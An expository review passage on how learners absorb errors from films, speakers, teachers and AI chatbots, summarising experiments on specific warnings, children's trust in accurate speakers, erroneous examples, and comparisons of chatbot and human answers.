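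A warning works much better if it names the error. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues had people study accurate history texts and watch clips from feature films on the same topics. When a clip contradicted the text, people often recalled the film's version a week later, up to half the time according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*, and some were sure they had read it in the text. A general reminder that films can be inaccurate didn't prevent this, but a specific warning about the error in the clip substantially reduced it. Butler went further in WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*, saying the specific warning "completely negated" it. In a later paper with the same main title, Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) found that asking students to look out for inaccuracies didn't reduce the number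 they learned.

A teacher can warn students about specific mistakes in a film because the film is the same at every showing. A chatbot writes a new reply for each student, so usually nobody has read it beforehand. The general warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments seemed to help, but the participants already knew a correct method.

In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* (Mullet, Umanath and Marsh, 2014), some people read the correct facts a few minutes before the stories, while others answered questions about those facts from memory. Reading the facts just beforehand protected people from learning the stories' errors, but recalling the facts did not. The researchers suggest that retrieving a fact may even help people learn a false version of it.

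This complicates the advice to work out an answer before looking at the AI's. In the skin experiment, people who made their own diagnosis first were better at resisting wrong predictions. But they were deciding about the current case, while Mullet and colleagues tested what people said later. A student who wants protection from a chatbot's possible errors might do better to read a page of the textbook first than to quiz themselves.

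### Judging the speaker

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Some assess whether the source is competent and honest, and others check whether the content fits what the listener already believes. The fiction experiments show that the check on content often fails. The evidence on the check on sources is more encouraging.

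*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments in which 119 preschool children listened to two adults. In one experiment, one adult named objects correctly and the other got them wrong. The adults then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the adult who had been right and to accept that adult's name for the object, but three-year-olds did not. In another experiment, one adult knew the objects' names and the other admitted not knowing them, and both age groups trusted the one who knew. Even three-year-olds can thus use an admission of ignorance to decide whom to trust, but chatbots often don't give one when they are wrong.

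Three-year-olds can also track errors if the task is easier. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes a later version that kept each speaker in the same place, repeated what each had said, and had one speaker make four errors and the other none. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) also varied how often the speakers erred. Three-year-olds chose the better speaker only if that speaker had never made a mistake, while four-year-olds did so even when the better speaker was right three times out of four. The four-year-olds were therefore comparing rates of error, as learners need to do when a source gives half-true explanations.

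A record of accuracy can outweigh other reasons for trust. Corriveau and colleagues describe an experiment by Jaswal and Neely in which young children at first trusted an adult more than another child, but trusted the child more if the adult proved inaccurate and the child did not. *I Don't Believe What You Said Before* (Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel, 2020) reports that preschoolers also discount what a speaker has already told them once they learn that the speaker is inaccurate. The adults in the waterworks experiment showed no such effect, though they were judging an accusation against a company rather than learning a new word.

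These children already knew the names of the first objects, so they could tell who was wrong, and the bad speaker was wrong often enough to stand out. A student with a chatbot often lacks both advantages. A chatbot that seldom errs may correctly answer every question the student can check, so the student learns that it is usually reliable but not where it fails.

Adults also use what they know about a source, though the evidence is less consistent. In *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022) gave students stories told by narrators who were either studious with an excellent memory, or forgetful and irresponsible. Across three experiments, readers repeated or accepted fewer false facts from the forgetful narrators, but remembered true facts equally well from both.

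Houts found a different result in a master's thesis. Her unreliable narrators stated two blatant falsehoods, such as that the Pilgrims had sailed on the Titanic, rather than describing themselves as unreliable. Readers learned fewer true facts from these narrators than from accurate ones, but she reports no corresponding drop in the false facts they learned. Perhaps readers knew what to doubt when a narrator described their own bad memory, but discounted the whole story when a narrator made absurd claims. Testing this would take an experiment with both kinds of narrator.

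People who assess the content of a claim can also be misled by their own views. In Abendroth and Richter (2026), *More than true or false*, people judged 56 claims on disputed topics such as biofuels. They made more errors with false claims that agreed with their views, and did so again in a larger experiment that took their knowledge of each claim into account. For example, someone who favours biofuels may accept the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel.

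### What teachers know, and mistakes made on purpose

Of all human sources, teachers are the most like a tutoring chatbot, and their knowledge has gaps too. In *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms*, Sadler and colleagues (2013) gave the same multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 pupils. They also asked the teachers to predict the most common wrong answer to each question.

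When a question had no popular wrong answer, pupils gained more if their teacher knew the right answer. When it did have one, they gained much more if the teacher could also name that wrong answer. A teacher who knows that pupils expect heavier objects to fall faster can address the belief directly, while one who knows only the correct physics may explain it well and leave the belief in place.

The study was observational, so teachers who knew their pupils' mistakes may have been better in other ways. It also measured gains in right answers, so it doesn't show whether pupils adopted their teachers' wrong ones. But the results suggest judging chatbots on whether they recognise the false rule behind a student's question, which accuracy audits don't test. A chatbot that didn't recognise it could teach poorly even if everything it said was right.

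Some teachers present errors deliberately. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle-school pupils work on decimals, the subject Benny had trouble with. Half of them found, explained and corrected a fictional pupil's mistakes. The others solved the same kinds of problems themselves and received feedback. The groups did about equally well on an immediate test. A week later, the pupils who had worked on mistakes were ahead by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a sizeable difference, although they had enjoyed the lesson less.

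The pupils knew that each of these solutions contained an error, and the lesson led them to the correct solution. A learner with a chatbot usually has neither advantage, so the result is weak evidence that accidental errors help people learn. But it helps explain why Steinbach and colleagues' learners could gain from feedback that was always wrong, if they had worked out that every message contained an error.

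Even labelled errors don't help everyone. *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007) found, in experiments on probability, that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped people who already knew a fair amount. People who knew little learned more from correct solutions alone, though marking the errors helped them. Beginners, who are least able to find a chatbot's errors, are therefore also the least likely to benefit from seeing them.

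### The same task or the same words, from a person and an AI

In the best-known direct comparison, *Is Stack Overflow obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They then showed a small group of programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

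Deutsch and Oca, who cite the study, write that participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human answers because of their clarity and professional tone. The programmers did so 35% of the time, so they preferred the human answer in most cases. The 52% figure comes from a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. The preference for its style could still matter, because newer models write at least as well. But ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, tone, content and accuracy, so the comparison can't show what made people prefer them, or whether it mattered that a machine had written them.

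To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) did this with news headlines, in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered people's ratings of accuracy for both true and false headlines, so it made them more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. Labelling a headline false had three times as large an effect.

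For longer texts, even this modest scepticism may disappear. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the argument changed people's views or how accurate they thought it was.

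The difference may arise because an argument gives readers more to judge than a headline does, so they rely less on who wrote it. Neither experiment shows that people trust a text more because an AI wrote it. If learners accept a chatbot's half-true explanations too readily, the wording and the circumstances are more likely reasons than the AI label. But people in both experiments were reading news or opinion, and someone who has chosen to ask a chatbot for help may regard it differently. A closer test would give beginners the same false explanation from a chatbot, a teacher or a textbook, and test them later to see who had kept the false rule.

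### Where AI may differ from other sources

Researchers have measured parts of several differences between AI and human sources, but the comparison itself often rests on argument.

| Difference | Measured | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | How often particular chatbots err on particular tasks | That a chatbot errs more, or less, than the person or book a learner would otherwise use |
| Signs of doubt | People are less confident in an AI's answer when it sounds unsure | That people signal their doubts more reliably than chatbots do |
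| Reputation | Children and adults take account of a speaker's reliability | That learners find it harder to judge a chatbot's record than a person's |
| Chance to question | A chatbot may give the same wrong answer every time | That a teacher would reconsider more carefully |
| Correction by others | A specific warning about a known error helps | That errors last longer in private chats than in published texts |

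Even the Stack Overflow study gives no error rate for people that can be compared with ChatGPT's, because it used answers that the askers had accepted as the reference for judging ChatGPT's. Other programmers have also voted on the answers that Stack Overflow shows readers, while a chatbot's reply comes straight from the model. A fairer comparison might set the chatbot against the first reply from whichever friend or tutor was available.

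People signal doubt by hesitating, changing the subject or offering to look something up. These signals aren't always sincere, and a confident teacher can be wrong. To compare them with a chatbot's expressions of doubt, researchers would need to record how often each source sounds unsure when it is right and when it is wrong.

Reputation is harder to judge when a source covers every subject. A pupil may learn that one teacher is good at physics and vague about history, but a chatbot answers questions on both in the same voice. A company may also replace the model behind the chatbot, which makes some of the learner's experience with it outdated. But a student may ask a chatbot more questions in a month than any teacher in a year, and so may have more chances to see it fail. Seeing failures seems to make people more careful than warnings do. Trattner cites research in which people who had seen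 an automated aid fail checked its advice more than people who had only been told that it could.

Learners can question a chatbot more freely than almost any other source, at any hour and without embarrassment. How much this helps them catch errors depends on whether the errors change from one answer to the next. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 basic mechanics questions, a hundred times each. It answered 11 correctly every time. It never answered three correctly, and for two of those it chose the same wrong option all hundred times. Two teachers who learned physics from different books might be less likely to share a mistake, though Deutsch and Oca didn't test teachers.

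Because these errors are so stable, someone can find them in advance. A physics teacher could ask the chatbot the course's questions before term and tell students which answers to distrust, much as Butler and colleagues warned people about particular errors in films. Such warnings wouldn't cover new explanations the chatbot generates during a conversation, which no one else will read unless the student shares them.

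Errors in published texts aren't always corrected quickly, even though many readers can object. The false rule about means and medians stayed in most of the textbooks von Hippel examined, although any reader could have checked it with a few lines of arithmetic. A company that finds an error in its chatbot may be able to fix it for all later users at once, but students who have already learned the false version still have to find out some other way.
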